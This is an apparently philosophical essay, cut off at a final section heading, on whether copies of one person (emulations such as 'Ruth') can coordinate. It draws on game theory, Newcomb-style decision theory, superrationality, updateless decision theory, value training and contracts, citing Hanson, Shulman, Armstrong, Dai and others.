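Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two charitable funds in different towns, each with $10,000. Each fund values a dollar spent against global warming at 2 and a dollar spent on clean streets in its own town at 3. Each therefore spends its money on local streets, though both would prefer that all the money went to fighting global warming.

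Two Ruths could get into this position without becoming any more selfish. Suppose each has £10,000 to give away and values a pound given to malaria at 2 units. After a year in Hull, the first copy values a pound given to a hostel there at 2.1. The second has moved to Bath and values a hostel there just as much, and neither cares about the other's hostel. Each gains 1,000 units by funding her own hostel instead of malaria, whatever the other does. They end up with 21,000 units each, when giving everything to malaria would have been worth 40,000 to both. If they had valued the hostels at 1.9, they would still be funding malaria together, so a small change in values can be harmless for years and then make the copies lose almost half of what they could have achieved.

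Restoring both copies from the saved state would end this disagreement, but not the one over running time. Shulman's superorganisms would also check their members' loyalties with psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. Hanson objects in *Shulman On Superorgs* that relying on short-lived copies of a single version could greatly reduce innovation. Copies who adapt to different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge that learning into one mind. An employer who keeps restarting a single version may get a worker who is decent at every task but much worse at each than a specialist. Hanson also expects that finding and removing differences in values could be quite expensive.

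Copies who still share a goal will also disagree more often about the facts as their experiences diverge. Sotala suggests that minds with very similar concepts would misunderstand each other less, which would help copies settle these disagreements, though this advantage should fade as their concepts diverge. But pooling evidence works only if each copy can believe the other's reports. A copy who has been testing bed nets in the field, and dreads being sent back, has a reason to say that the nets are holding up well.

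### Do matching values produce coordination?

In the same post, Hanson makes the stronger claim that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". He doesn't work through an example, but setting s = 1 in the games above is one way to test the claim.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, he is wrong. Copies who value each other's hours as much as their own will both work, without needing to talk or trust each other.

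The grant application is much more favorable to him. Two copies with s = 1, b = 10 and c = 5, who cannot confer and must use the same odds, do best if each goes to bed with probability 1/4. They miss the deadline one time in sixteen, and more than half the time both stay up when one would have been enough. Their average total is 11.25 units. Two selfish copies would get 10, and a pair who had agreed on a volunteer would get 15, so perfectly matching values make up only a quarter of the difference.

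A note on the door saying that the first copy does tonight's application would gain them all of it. This would work even for selfish copies, because once the first copy knows that the second is going to bed, she prefers 5 units to none. Archetti argues that animals also do better by taking turns than by leaving it to chance, and families of Florida scrub jays coordinate their watch for predators with little overlap. Selfish copies would still argue over whose name goes on the note, while copies with s = 1 would not mind.

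In the quality game, two agents with identical goals can still end up with the lowest quality. Suppose both have s = 1 but each expects the other to choose 0. Neither can improve the service alone, so neither has a reason to choose more than 0. To do better, each needs a reason to expect the other to choose a higher level.

Hanson is right, then, about problems where the copies have to settle who acts or what to expect. He also says that property rights, contracts and trade could cheaply provide most of the gains that Shulman attributes to shared values. The two Ruths in separate rooms would need an enforceable contract for that, whereas copies who cared enough about each other would not.

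### What these models leave out

A single weight is a crude measure of how much one copy cares about another's interests. Ruth might value the other copy's hours half as much as her own but give no weight to the other copy's wish to be the only woman Daniel loves. Nobody knows what weights human copies would have. Measurements of how identical twins cooperate offer some guidance, but twins don't remember having been one person.

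The volunteer calculation also assumes that the copies choose independently. That is doubtful on the first morning, because two minds in nearly the same state may reach the same decision for the same reasons, and each may take this into account. The calculation leaves out anything Ruth agreed to before she was copied.

Finally, each game happens only once. If the copies instead expect to share many jobs, even selfish ones can cooperate by threatening to idle forever after the first betrayal. With Axelrod's payoffs, a copy who idles gains two hours now and loses two in every later round. The threat works if the chance of another round is always at least one half, or about 37 percent if s = 0.2. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that this sort of cooperation can be brittle. In a model of players on a social network, gradual changes in conditions made the largest group that could sustain cooperation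 shrink suddenly from everybody to nobody. Copies who exist for a single short job, as in Shulman's scheme, have no later rounds to lose. Deleting them early would keep their values from drifting but also remove a selfish copy's best reason to work.

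## Whether copies who reason alike can avoid the conflict

In the games so far, each copy treated the other's choice as independent of her own. That assumption is hard to defend on the first morning, when the two Ruths have the same memories and habits of thought and face the same choice between working and idling. If one decides to idle, the other probably does too. Some decision theorists think this gives even a selfish copy a good enough reason to work.

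### The argument from thinking alike

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes a letter he sent to twenty friends, asking each to choose between cooperating and defecting without consulting anyone. The payoffs were the same as the Ruths', but in dollars instead of hours, and each friend played a single choice against all nineteen others. Everyone would get $57 if they all cooperated and $19 if they all defected. Hofstadter told them to get as much money for themselves as possible.

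Hofstadter hoped the players would reason that if there is a correct answer, every good reasoner will reach it, just as two schoolchildren at opposite ends of a country will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. The players will then all cooperate or all defect, and each earns three times as much if they all cooperate. Hofstadter calls people superrational if they reason this way and can count on one another to do so. The argument doesn't assume that one player's choice influences another's. A child who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 doesn't change anyone else's paper, but she now expects the others to have written 39 too.

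Fourteen of the friends defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15. Some of the six hadn't followed the argument either. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to report him as a defector.

Hofstadter had to assume that his friends were all rational and that reason gives only one answer, but neither assumption is needed for copies. Oesterheld observes in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that exact copies in exactly the same situation must choose alike if their minds work deterministically. Oesterheld adds in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* that someone could run such a game with emulations, for instance by making nineteen copies of one and having them play.

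If the first Ruth decides to idle because the second is sure to work, the second will idle for the same reason, so neither can exploit their likeness by leaving the work to the other. Oesterheld imagines a similar case in which a player called Dennis would like everyone to follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". But another player, Dana, has just as good a reason to want an exception for Dana.

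Copies who reason alike will make the same choice, but they may all make the worse one. Sidney Nagel, one of the fourteen defectors, wanted to cooperate and lost sleep over it, but he couldn't justify it because nothing he did would affect the others. Twenty copies of Nagel would all have defected and received $19 each.

### Newcomb's problem

Nagel was taking one side in a long dispute about a puzzle called Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. You see two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. Someone who is good at predicting such choices has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that one, and left it empty if she expected you to take both.

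Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it brings about. They would take both boxes, because their choice can't change what is in the opaque box and taking both leaves them $1,000 richer than taking only that one. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by what they should expect if they perform it. They would take only the opaque box, because people who do so usually find a million dollars in it. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30 percent of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes and about 20 percent favoured taking one.

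Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that the Prisoner's Dilemma consists of two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner. In his version, each prisoner can take $1,000, and each gets a million if and only if the other declines the thousand. Lewis thinks the ideal way to predict whether he would take the thousand is to make a replica of him, offer it the same choice and watch what it does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other prisoner serves as a replica, good or poor, and each Ruth is a very good replica of the other. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, defends Lewis's comparison of the two problems against later objections.

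Lewis himself would take the thousand, which he calls ratting, however alike the two prisoners are and however certain they are that they will decide the same way. His choice does not affect his partner's, and ratting leaves him $1,000 better off whatever his partner does.

Prisoners don't have to be very alike for the two theories to disagree. If r is the smaller prize divided by the larger, evidential theory recommends declining the thousand when the chance that the two decide alike is above (1 + r)/2, which is only 50.05 percent for these sums. The Ruths must be more alike, because idling gains them more relative to what they stand to lose. If q is the chance that they choose alike, a selfish copy expects 3q hours from working and 5(1 − q) + q from idling, so working is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. If a copy gives the other's hours weight s relative to its own, the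 threshold falls to 5(1 − s)/(7 − 3s), which is 60 percent when s = 1/4.

### Is the likeness a reason to work?

Neal's recent defence of causal decision theory, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), seems at first to offer copies a way to avoid the conflict. Neal argues that a predictor could be almost perfect only by simulating your thoughts. On a common view of consciousness, the simulation would be conscious and couldn't tell whether it was you or the simulation. So while you deliberate, you may be the simulation. If you are, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in it. Even a causal theorist should then take one box.

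This doesn't help two selfish Ruths. As Oesterheld notes, a simulated chooser has this causal reason only if it cares about the money the real person will get. The benefit a Ruth causes by working goes to the other copy. Neal still recommends defecting in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where two different people care only about their own rewards.

Evidential decision theorists reply that a copy who works can expect that the other worked too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on agents that model themselves along with their surroundings, defends cooperation between identical AI agents on these grounds, since an agent that correctly expects its copy to match its choice will earn more by cooperating.

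The usual objection is that a choice can be evidence of a bad outcome without causing it. Oesterheld borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, in which people with a certain gene tend to chew gum and also tend to die of throat abscesses. The gum protects them. Among people with the gene, 89 percent of those who chew die, compared with 99 percent of those who don't. But chewing suggests that one has the gene, so evidential theory seems to imply that people should avoid gum even though it would help them. Oesterheld answers that the gene makes people chew whatever they think about the theory, whereas copies' choices match because the same reasoning produces both. Someone can therefore chew the gum and still cooperate with her copy.

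Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2017, starts from that shared reasoning. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), which concerns a game whose players submit strategies in advance, gives the theory's question as "what should authors like me submit?" Ruth would ask what conclusion the copies' shared reasoning should reach. If that conclusion is to work, both copies work.

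The two sides hardly disagree about what will happen. Lewis accepts that a prisoner who doesn't rat will probably have a partner who doesn't rat either, but he thinks a prisoner should compare his options while holding his partner's choice fixed. For exact copies, two of the four combinations in that comparison can never occur, because one Ruth can't work while the other idles. It is hard to see why a copy should be guided by the five hours she would get in a situation that can't arise. But the likeness helps only copies who treat it as a reason when deciding what to do. If Ruth had accepted the causal argument before the machine copied her, both copies would accept it too, and each would end the day with one hour.

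### Volunteers who think alike

The malaria grant is harder, because if a hundred copies all stay up to finish the application, ninety-nine of them have wasted the night. They also can't choose one of themselves for the job by identical reasoning. In Hofstadter's example, you want to hear one concert and would like Jane, who shares your taste in music, to go to another and tell you about it. Her report would be valuable because she hears music as you do, but for the same reason she will insist on going to your concert.

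In Douglas Hofstadter's Platonia Dilemma, a trillionaire offers a billion dollars to one of twenty people if that person is the only one to send a telegram. Hofstadter's solution is for everyone to send one with the same probability. If they all reason alike, each should roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular number comes up. Exactly one person then sends a telegram about 38 percent of the time.

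The same method works better for the grant. As before, the grant is worth b to each of n copies, staying up costs a copy c, and each goes to bed with probability g. This time, each copy knows that whatever g she settles on, the others will settle on it too. She gets the grant unless all n go to bed, and she pays c if she stays up, so on average she gets

b(1 − gⁿ) − c(1 − g).

Raising g saves her c for each unit of g but loses her nbgⁿ⁻¹ through a greater risk of missing the deadline. The best g makes these equal:

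gⁿ⁻¹ = c/(nb), so the chance that nobody volunteers is gⁿ = (c/(nb))^(n/(n−1)).

If staying up is half as bad for a copy as the grant is good for her, two copies who reason alike should each go to bed with probability 1/4. They then miss the deadline about 6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for independent selfish copies. With a hundred copies who reason alike, about five stay up on average, and the chance of missing the deadline is about 0.5 percent, compared with about 50 percent for independent selfish copies. If the grant is worth 10 units to each copy and staying up takes away 5, the hundred get about 969 units in total. They would get 500 by choosing independently and 995 by agreeing on one volunteer.

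These chances of failure equal those of copies with s = 1 who choose independently. When all the copies use the same odds, they have the same prospects, so the odds that are best for one are best for the group. In this game, linked decisions make selfish copies act as copy-altruistic ones would.

The copies do need separate dice. If their computers generated random numbers from the same starting point, every copy would get the same number, and they would all stay up or all go to bed. Each copy also has to act on her roll. Suppose one of two copies rolls a number that means she should stay up. The other has only a one-in-four chance of being in bed, so by staying up the first would lose 5 units and gain 2.5 on average. A causal reasoner would therefore go to bed. Hofstadter answers that someone who would ignore the die never really decided to follow it. If one copy would ignore hers, the other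 would too.

### A bet on how many copies exist

In the grant case, each copy knows how many others there are. In Armstrong's version of the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, the copies don't know this. In one variant, a fair coin decides whether a machine creates one woman (heads) or two identical women in identical rooms (tails). Each woman who wakes may buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If there are two women, they can't tell themselves apart, so both will buy or both will refuse. How much a selfish woman should be willing to pay depends on what "selfish" means.

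Armstrong works only with the coin's ordinary odds and what the woman cares about. He doesn't try to settle how likely tails is from her point of view. Philosophers disagree about whether the answer is a half or two-thirds, and agreeing on one would not settle what she should do. A causal theorist who says two-thirds will generally make the same decisions as an evidential theorist who says a half.

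A non-indexical Beauty puts all her winnings into her cause. If she buys, the cause loses x on heads and gains 2(1 − x) on tails, because two women buy. The average is 1 − 3x/2, so she should pay up to £2/3. An altruist who adds up everyone's welfare gets the same answer. A copy-altruist who averages her copies' welfare counts tails as a gain of only 1 − x. Her average is 1/2 − x, so she pays up to £1/2. (If she also averages over a large population of other people, her price rises to just below £2/3.)

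In the selfish case, Armstrong calls the two possible women Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. After heads, only one of them exists, and each is equally likely to be that one. The table gives the value of buying for Sleeping Beauty. The first three rows of values are Armstrong's, and the last two follow from them.

| | Chance | Total-altruistic | Average-altruistic | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
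|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Average | | 1 − 3x/2 | 1/2 − x | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 1/2 − x |
| Highest price | | £2/3 | £1/2 | £2/3 | £1/2 |

The two selfish columns differ only when Snow White exists alone, because only a psychologically selfish Sleeping Beauty counts Snow White's loss as her own. If the coupon costs 60p, the physically selfish woman expects to gain 5p and buys it, while the psychologically selfish one expects to lose 10p and refuses. Strangely, the physically selfish woman makes the same bet as a total altruist, even though she has the narrower idea of "me".

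Armstrong's argument for these selfish prices is weaker than his argument for the others. For a non-indexical or altruistic Beauty, he can imagine an earlier Beauty who works out the best policy and commits herself to it. Her copies would keep the commitment because they want what she wanted. He argues that their choice should be the same even if there was no earlier Beauty, because their history shouldn't affect it. But selfish copies have different preferences, so he doesn't assume that an earlier Beauty could commit them to a policy.

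He therefore adds a principle called "irrelevant inside details". Agents should choose the same way in two situations that have the same setup and the same possible linked decisions, if each decision has the same value for each agent in both. The psychologically selfish column matches the average-altruistic one, so the price is the same in those two cases. The physically selfish average is half the total-altruistic one, but halving every value changes no preference, so the price is the same in those two cases as well.

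A causal theorist can object that this principle assumes the evidential view by considering only outcomes in which the women choose alike. Armstrong replies that selfish agents would all gain if everyone followed the principle, so they would want everyone to follow it. That is true, but a selfish agent might prefer that everyone except her follow it, which is the Prisoner's Dilemma again.

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory extends the approach to agents who aren't identical. It relies on a "self-confirming linking", a belief about how two agents' choices are related that comes true if both hold it. In a prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners who believe they will choose alike both cooperate, which makes the belief true. If they instead believe they will make opposite choices, both defect, so the belief is false. An agent who follows the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone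 who would do the same, then makes the best choice given that link. Armstrong claims that agents can gain by following the theory, but he doesn't claim that it is the ideal theory of rational choice.

### Not knowing which copy one is

A selfish copy may also help another because, for all she knows, she is the one who needs help. Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, imagines Dr. Evil safe in a battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message saying that it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation, and that the duplicate is reading the same message. The Force will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to duplicates. Elga argues that he should surrender anyway, because he ought to think it as likely that he is the duplicate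 as that he is Dr. Evil.

Elga argues that Dr. Evil can't simply trust his memory of growing up as Dr. Evil. He imagines a man called Al, whom researchers duplicate in his sleep. They also toss a coin that has a 10 percent chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, they wake only Al, and if it lands tails, they wake only the duplicate. Whoever wakes up remembers being Al. If he trusted that memory, he would be confident that the coin had landed heads, even if it had landed tails. But he learned nothing about the coin by waking, so he should still give heads a probability of only 10 percent.

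Now suppose the researchers wake both men however the coin lands, and let a be one man's confidence that he is Al. He should give "heads, and I am Al" a probability of 0.1a, and "tails, and I am the duplicate" a probability of 0.9(1 − a). If he learned that one of these was true, but not which, he would know exactly what the man who woke alone knew, so he should again give heads a probability of 0.1. This requires 0.1a to be one ninth of 0.9(1 − a), so a is 1/2.

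When Ruth's copies woke behind closed doors and voted for the second copy's three years, they relied on the same equal odds. They didn't need linked decisions, since a causal theorist could vote the same way on the grounds that her vote might win her the three years. But this kind of ignorance doesn't help with the joint job, because she still does better by idling whichever copy she is.

Elga is uneasy about where his argument leads. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as his own and facing torture if it surrendered. He would then have to think that he was probably one of the brains. The Force could respond by making thousands of duplicates, and he could respond with millions. If this reasoning is right, whoever can make the most duplicates can control what a selfish copy does.

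### Where the argument stops working

If only one copy has a choice, the other makes no decision that could match hers. In Wei Dai's example, only one copy of an egoist gets to choose, and she can either take one unit of pleasure or give the other copy two. Her generosity would not be evidence that anyone will be generous to her.

Linked decisions also give little guidance when the copies have different roles. Suppose the owner offers one schedule that gives the first copy five hours and the second two, and another that reverses these figures. The copies are in separate rooms and get nothing unless they name the same schedule. If each follows the rule "name the one that is better for me", they name different schedules, and the same happens if each names the one that is better for the other. They need a rule such as "favour the first copy", but then they disagree about which copy it should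 favour. If each tossed a separate coin to choose a schedule, each would get an average of 1.75 hours, which is less than the two hours the worse-off copy gets under either schedule.

Armstrong says that cooperation between agents in different positions becomes a negotiation over who gets most of the gain. His theory is incomplete without an agreed method of dividing that gain. Fourny (2017), who formalizes superrationality, likewise states his results for symmetric games, in which the players' positions are interchangeable.

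A copy who knows which outcome favours her also has less reason to cooperate. After Ruth's copies open their doors, both may still follow the same rule, "vote for whatever gives me the most", but the rule now leads them to vote differently. If the first copy gave up her year, she would get nothing in return, since the second was going to vote for the three years anyway.

Learning what the others have chosen has a similar effect. Hofstadter would cooperate even if the other players' answers were already in sealed envelopes on his desk, because he could still infer their answers from his own choice. If he opened the envelopes first, he would learn nothing more about their answers by choosing. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reads the players' postcards and tells each of them that nearly all the others are going to defect. Each player then does better by defecting, and the same would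 be true if the postal worker had said that everyone was going to cooperate, so the information makes them all worse off.

Oesterheld favours updatelessness, following the policy one would have chosen before learning the information. Voting for the three years was the better policy behind the closed door, so an updateless first copy would still vote that way after reading her number. A selfish copy would find this hard, because by then she knows she is giving up a year for somebody else.

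Experience can make the copies reason differently. Most differences don't matter, such as Oesterheld's examples of copies who have forgotten different childhood memories or who read their instructions in different fonts. But if the first Ruth spends a month reading Hofstadter while the second reads Lewis, the first may work while the second idles, in which case the second gets five hours and the first gets none. A change in values can have the same effect. Armstrong points out that an altruist and a selfish agent who both follow his theory may have unlinked decisions, because they would choose differently even if they believed their decisions were linked.

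A much weaker likeness can be enough in a large group. If one of the 12,000 Ruths spends a day campaigning for the law against deletion, her own work gains her only a hundredth of a day. But if her decision to campaign is a sign that each of the others is 0.8 percentage points more likely to campaign, she can expect about a hundred more campaigners, whose work together gains her about a day. The same figure, 0.008, is the weight on each of the others' interests that would make her campaign out of concern for them, because many small chances of help add up in the same way as many small concerns.

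In other games, a little doubt is enough to stop copies cooperating. In a dilemma that Hofstadter credits to his friend Bob Wolf, twenty people each have a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who held back get nothing. Holding back seems the obvious choice until a player notices her own doubts and realises that the others probably have them too. If the players choose independently, pushing pays more on average once each of the others has about an 11 percent chance of pushing. Copies may be especially prone to pushing for this reason, since each has good evidence that the others share her doubts.

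Even when linked decisions get both Ruths to work, each would rather have idled while the other worked. An owner who saw only their timesheets couldn't tell these Ruths from two copies who cared about each other. Suppose he told the first copy that the second had already finished her half of the job. A copy-altruistic Ruth would carry on working, because six hours between them is better than five. A selfish Ruth would stop and take the five hours for herself, unless she was updateless.

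## What a person can settle before being copied

Suppose the owner tells Ruth over dinner that only the first copy will have a choice tomorrow. That copy can take one unit of pleasure for herself or give two units to the second copy. In this case, from Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?*, an egoist hopes in the evening for the two units but takes the one in the morning. Linked decisions can't help here, but Ruth can still act that evening. By her evening preferences, the morning choice would lose one unit, so she should accept any remedy that reduces the two copies' combined pleasure by less than that.

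Shulman argues generally that if A creates B and C and cares equally about both, A will probably do best by her own values if B and C care equally about each other. If B can gain g by doing something that makes C lose h, A wants B to hold back whenever g is less than h. If B gives C's interests weight s relative to her own, she holds back only when g is less than s · h. So A and B disagree whenever g/h lies between s and 1. In Dai's case g/h is one half, so any weight above one half would be enough to make B hold back. But Ruth can't know at dinner what other offers will come, and only s = 1 makes the copies choose as she would like every time.

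This works even if A cares about nobody except her own future selves, but she does have to act before the copying.

### Three designs for a selfish agent

Dai came to this case by asking how to build a selfish agent. He found three designs, and copying affects each differently.

An agent of the first design values its own perceptions. For example, AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, chooses actions by the rewards it expects to receive. One commenter thinks human selfishness needs no further explanation than that you are "only plumbed into your own nervous system" and feel nobody else's pain. Before being copied, an agent of this design looks forward to the pleasures of both copies, but each copy will look forward only to its own. The agent therefore has a reason to change itself before it is copied.

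In the second design, the agent has a fixed goal about the world, and that goal includes a detailed description of the agent. The agent's copies share this goal, so the agent has no reason to change it.

Like Ruth's first copy at her door, an agent of the third design cares about everyone at first and about fewer people after each observation. It too can foresee the change and would want to prevent it.

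Dai originally objected to the first and third designs with a puzzle called Counterfactual Mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks you for £100. On heads, it gives you £10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth £4,950 on average. Once you have seen tails, paying only loses you £100. An agent of the first design refuses because paying would improve nothing it will ever perceive, and an agent of the third refuses because it no longer cares about the version of itself that saw heads. Before the toss, both would have gained by turning themselves into agents that pay.

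When a commenter replied that the puzzle seems to have no right answer, Dai offered the copying case as an objection that may be easier to accept. It probably is, because the second copy is a real person who gets two units, while somebody who has seen tails in the puzzle pays for the sake of a winner who doesn't exist.

### Freezing or rewinding selfish values

Dai expects an artificial agent of the third design to turn itself into an agent of the second, permanently fixing whatever values it has at that moment. Whether copies then share a goal depends on when the values are fixed. If Ruth fixed hers at dinner, both copies would inherit her concern for each of them and so share a goal. If the first copy fixed hers only after reading her number, she would care only about herself, and the conflict would become permanent.

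A person might instead undo the narrowing, as Dai suggests, by rewinding her values. If she rewinds them to before her first observation, she is no longer selfish at all and cares as much about strangers as about her copies. Shulman's argument requires much less, since rewinding by a single night would restore the first copy's concern for the second. But it is hard to see why she should stop there. If it was a mistake to stop caring about the second copy because of a number on a door, earlier observations may have narrowed her concern just as arbitrarily.

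People also probably have no unselfish starting point to return to. One of Dai's commenters suggests that an infant must first form a concept of a person that covers both itself and others. It then learns to care about itself and about others at different rates, depending on how strongly it shares other people's feelings. Another commenter imagines agents with random preferences who can spend effort on their own survival or on someone else's. After a few generations, most survivors are those who helped themselves, along with a few small, unstable groups whose members help each other. Dai accepts that evolution would have made us selfish, but says he was asking how that selfishness works as a decision procedure. If the first commenter is right, an adult who went back to their earliest values would have those of an infant who doesn't yet know there are other people to care about.

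Dai mentions a third possibility, keeping the inconsistent values. Someone might do this to avoid making decisions in too alien a way. Ruth could reasonably keep hers if she expected few offers like tomorrow's, since she would lose only a unit or so on each.

### Selfishness in updateless decision theory

Dai's question draws on his own theory, updateless decision theory. An agent that follows the theory keeps to the policy it would have chosen in advance. It also keeps one ranking of whole worlds, wherever in the world it turns out to be. Its copies therefore rank worlds identically, and the first copy would give away the two units. Most people seem to be selfish in a way that such a ranking can't represent.

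Armstrong responded to this problem in 2014 by arguing that "selfish" is too incomplete a description to conflict with the theory, because it gives a ranking only for worlds in which nobody copies the person. Many complete rankings match it for those worlds, and Armstrong thinks it is pointless to argue about which of them is truly selfish.

Armstrong does think some preferences are worse than others by their own standards. His example is a causal decision theorist who values all her own future versions and no other copies. She wants her duplicates to cooperate, because that is best for her as she is now, but each duplicate will inherit her indifference to other copies and treat the other as a rival. Armstrong lists three solutions. She could adopt updateless decision theory, remain a causal decision theorist and commit herself in advance, or value all copies equally.

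He applies the same standard to the way people discount the future. Suppose Ruth values a pleasure t days away at 1/(1 + t) of the same pleasure today. She now prefers three units in eleven days to two units in ten days, because 3/12 is more than 2/11. Ten days later, she will prefer two units at once to three the next day, which are worth only 1.5 to her. So she has a reason to bind her later self even if she is never copied. If each day's delay instead reduced the value by a fixed percentage, as in exponential discounting, her preference would never reverse.

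A set of values can pass this test without being sensible. Armstrong points out that the test can't rule out an agent who thinks she is a different person at every moment and cares about none of the others. She would soon die, and by her own values that wouldn't be a problem. The test shows that Ruth has something to gain by acting tonight, but it doesn't show that the selfish copy who takes one unit tomorrow is making a mistake.

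*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time. Earlier work required agents to prove that their actions would meet some criterion. Löb's theorem was an obstacle to this because it limits how far a system can prove that its own proofs are sound. The paper instead sketches results for agents who maximise expected utility, including several versions of updateless decision theory. Ruth is not an expected utility maximiser, so she has to rely on cruder methods, either training herself to care about both copies or binding them by contract.

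### Changing the values

Shulman proposes large-scale trials of training methods to improve copies' skills, and he would strengthen their loyalty the same way. He would also choose people to emulate partly for their values and their views about personal identity. Ruth has already been chosen, so she needs the training. But if she tests a hundred courses of training on a hundred copies, the ninety-nine who get the worse courses will still be selfish enough to object to being deleted. Unless someone forces the copies to take part, they must already be willing to sacrifice themselves, which is what the training is supposed to teach them.

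If Ruth has a method that works for changing her values, she should use it before the machine copies her. Both copies then wake with the new values, so neither goes through a selfish period in which it could refuse them.

Hanson doubts that the change would be easy. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he suggests that Shulman thinks of a mind's values as a small file, which is no harder to keep the same everywhere than to vary. Hanson thinks values may not be so separate from the rest of a large mind. He adds that genetic and cultural evolution have been fitting people into loyal teams for a long time, so pushing them further would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. Editing the emulation's software directly looks even riskier. Shulman himself expects most such experiments to leave emulations impaired or mentally ill.

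If the training works, it needs no enforcement, and it covers offers that nobody foresaw at dinner and work that nobody can watch. A copy who cares about the other as much as herself has no reason to pretend to be busy. Ordinary learning may weaken the training, though. When the first copy gives the second an hour, the first remembers the boredom of waiting and the second remembers the fun. After many such hours, the first may become less generous even if she still approves of generosity.

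A copy with the new values approves of them, so she is unlikely to complain that she never agreed to them. Her approval is weak evidence that the training was fair, since training in blind obedience would also produce approval. A stronger reason to think it fair is that Ruth chose it for herself, knowing what it would do to her.

### Binding copies who stay selfish

Hanson would leave the copies' values alone and rely on property rights, contracts and trade. He points out that emulations have an advantage over other parties to a contract, because they can agree to the terms of a copy's life before it exists. They might agree that a copy will start with certain resources and stop running when it can no longer pay for itself. Hanson compares this to farmers, who have long faced starvation if their land didn't yield enough. He expects some selection for people who accept such deals peacefully,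 but much less than it would take to produce devotion to a superorganism.

Ruth could deal with tomorrow's choice by signing a contract at dinner. The contract would require a copy who takes the single unit to give the other copy something worth more than a unit. A selfish first copy would then lose by taking the single unit, so she would do better to give the second copy the two units.

If the owner were offering hours instead of pleasure, the copies could manage without the contract. In the morning, the second copy could promise the first copy an hour and a half of her two hours. Both would be better off than if the first took her single hour, provided that the first could hold the second to her promise. Pleasure is harder to hand over, as are some of the things Ruth cares about most.

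In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) works through the terms a contract lawyer might accept for a copy of herself. The original keeps her unique possessions, such as a painting, and her exclusive associations, such as a spouse or a job, while the copy starts from scratch. The lawyer may agree if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, even if it starts in debt for its own hardware. If the hardware costs £60,000, and the copy earns £40,000 a year and needs £25,000 a year to find life worth living, it could repay the loan in four years, ignoring interest.

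Terms like these would settle who keeps the university post before there are two people to argue over it. But Ruth may agree to an arrangement that leaves one copy much worse off. Suppose that keeping everything together is worth 10 to the copy who gets it and leaves the other with a life worth 2, while sharing gives each of them 5. If Ruth adds up the values, she will prefer the unequal split, which totals 12, to sharing, which totals 10, and sign. The copy left with 2 will remember having thought it was an excellent deal. Drawing lots for the two roles would give each copy a fair chance, but it wouldn't make the loser better off.

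The contract also needs a court and something for the copies to forfeit. A copy who owns nothing, or whom the owner will delete on Friday, has little to fear from a fine, so Ruth should leave a deposit with a third party before the copying. The court must also find out which copy broke the agreement. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) raises the same problem for AI agents that can copy, split and merge. A guilty copy might delete herself and leave a fresh one who remembers nothing. Armstrong's view of punishment would let the court fine the fresh copy anyway, because the guilty copy presumably cared what would happen to the fresh one, and expecting the fine would have deterred her.

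A powerful employer may see no need for contracts. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in Econlib (2016) that, moral and legal barriers aside, the only self-interested reason not to treat workers as slaves is that employers don't know how much their workers can do. With copying, an employer could find out by running a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, then threaten all the others with horrible pain if they achieve less. He could also choose docile people to copy, so Caplan sees little reason to fear an organised rebellion.

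Hanson gives part of an answer in his reply to Shulman. Emulations will need property rights anyway, to stop copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them, and extending those rights to dealings among copies of one person should then take little extra effort. But this assumes that emulations get property rights, and Caplan's argument implies that their employers would have a strong motive to prevent that. Hanson also noted in 1994 that, even with such rights, someone could torture an uploaded mind without leaving physical evidence. Training would protect Ruth no better, since an owner who controls the copying can train the copies to be loyal to him.

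### "I never agreed to this"

The next morning, the first copy may say that Ruth signed the contract, not her. Her memory of picking up the pen is evidence against this. She will also have trouble claiming half the house, because if Ruth's signature on the contract doesn't bind her, it is unclear why Ruth's signature on the deeds should benefit her.

This reply doesn't work against a copy whom the contract left with a debt and no house. She isn't claiming any of Ruth's property, and she couldn't have refused the terms before she existed. Parents can't sign a future child into debt, even if the child will have a happy life. Hanson's lawyer asks whether the copy would find life worth living, but that standard would permit terms that leave her barely glad to be alive. A court could reasonably enforce the clauses that divide Ruth's property but refuse to enforce one that deletes a copy when her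 money runs out. Hanson would probably object that investors won't lend to copies on those terms, so some copies who would have been glad to exist will never be made.

### Copies made at different times

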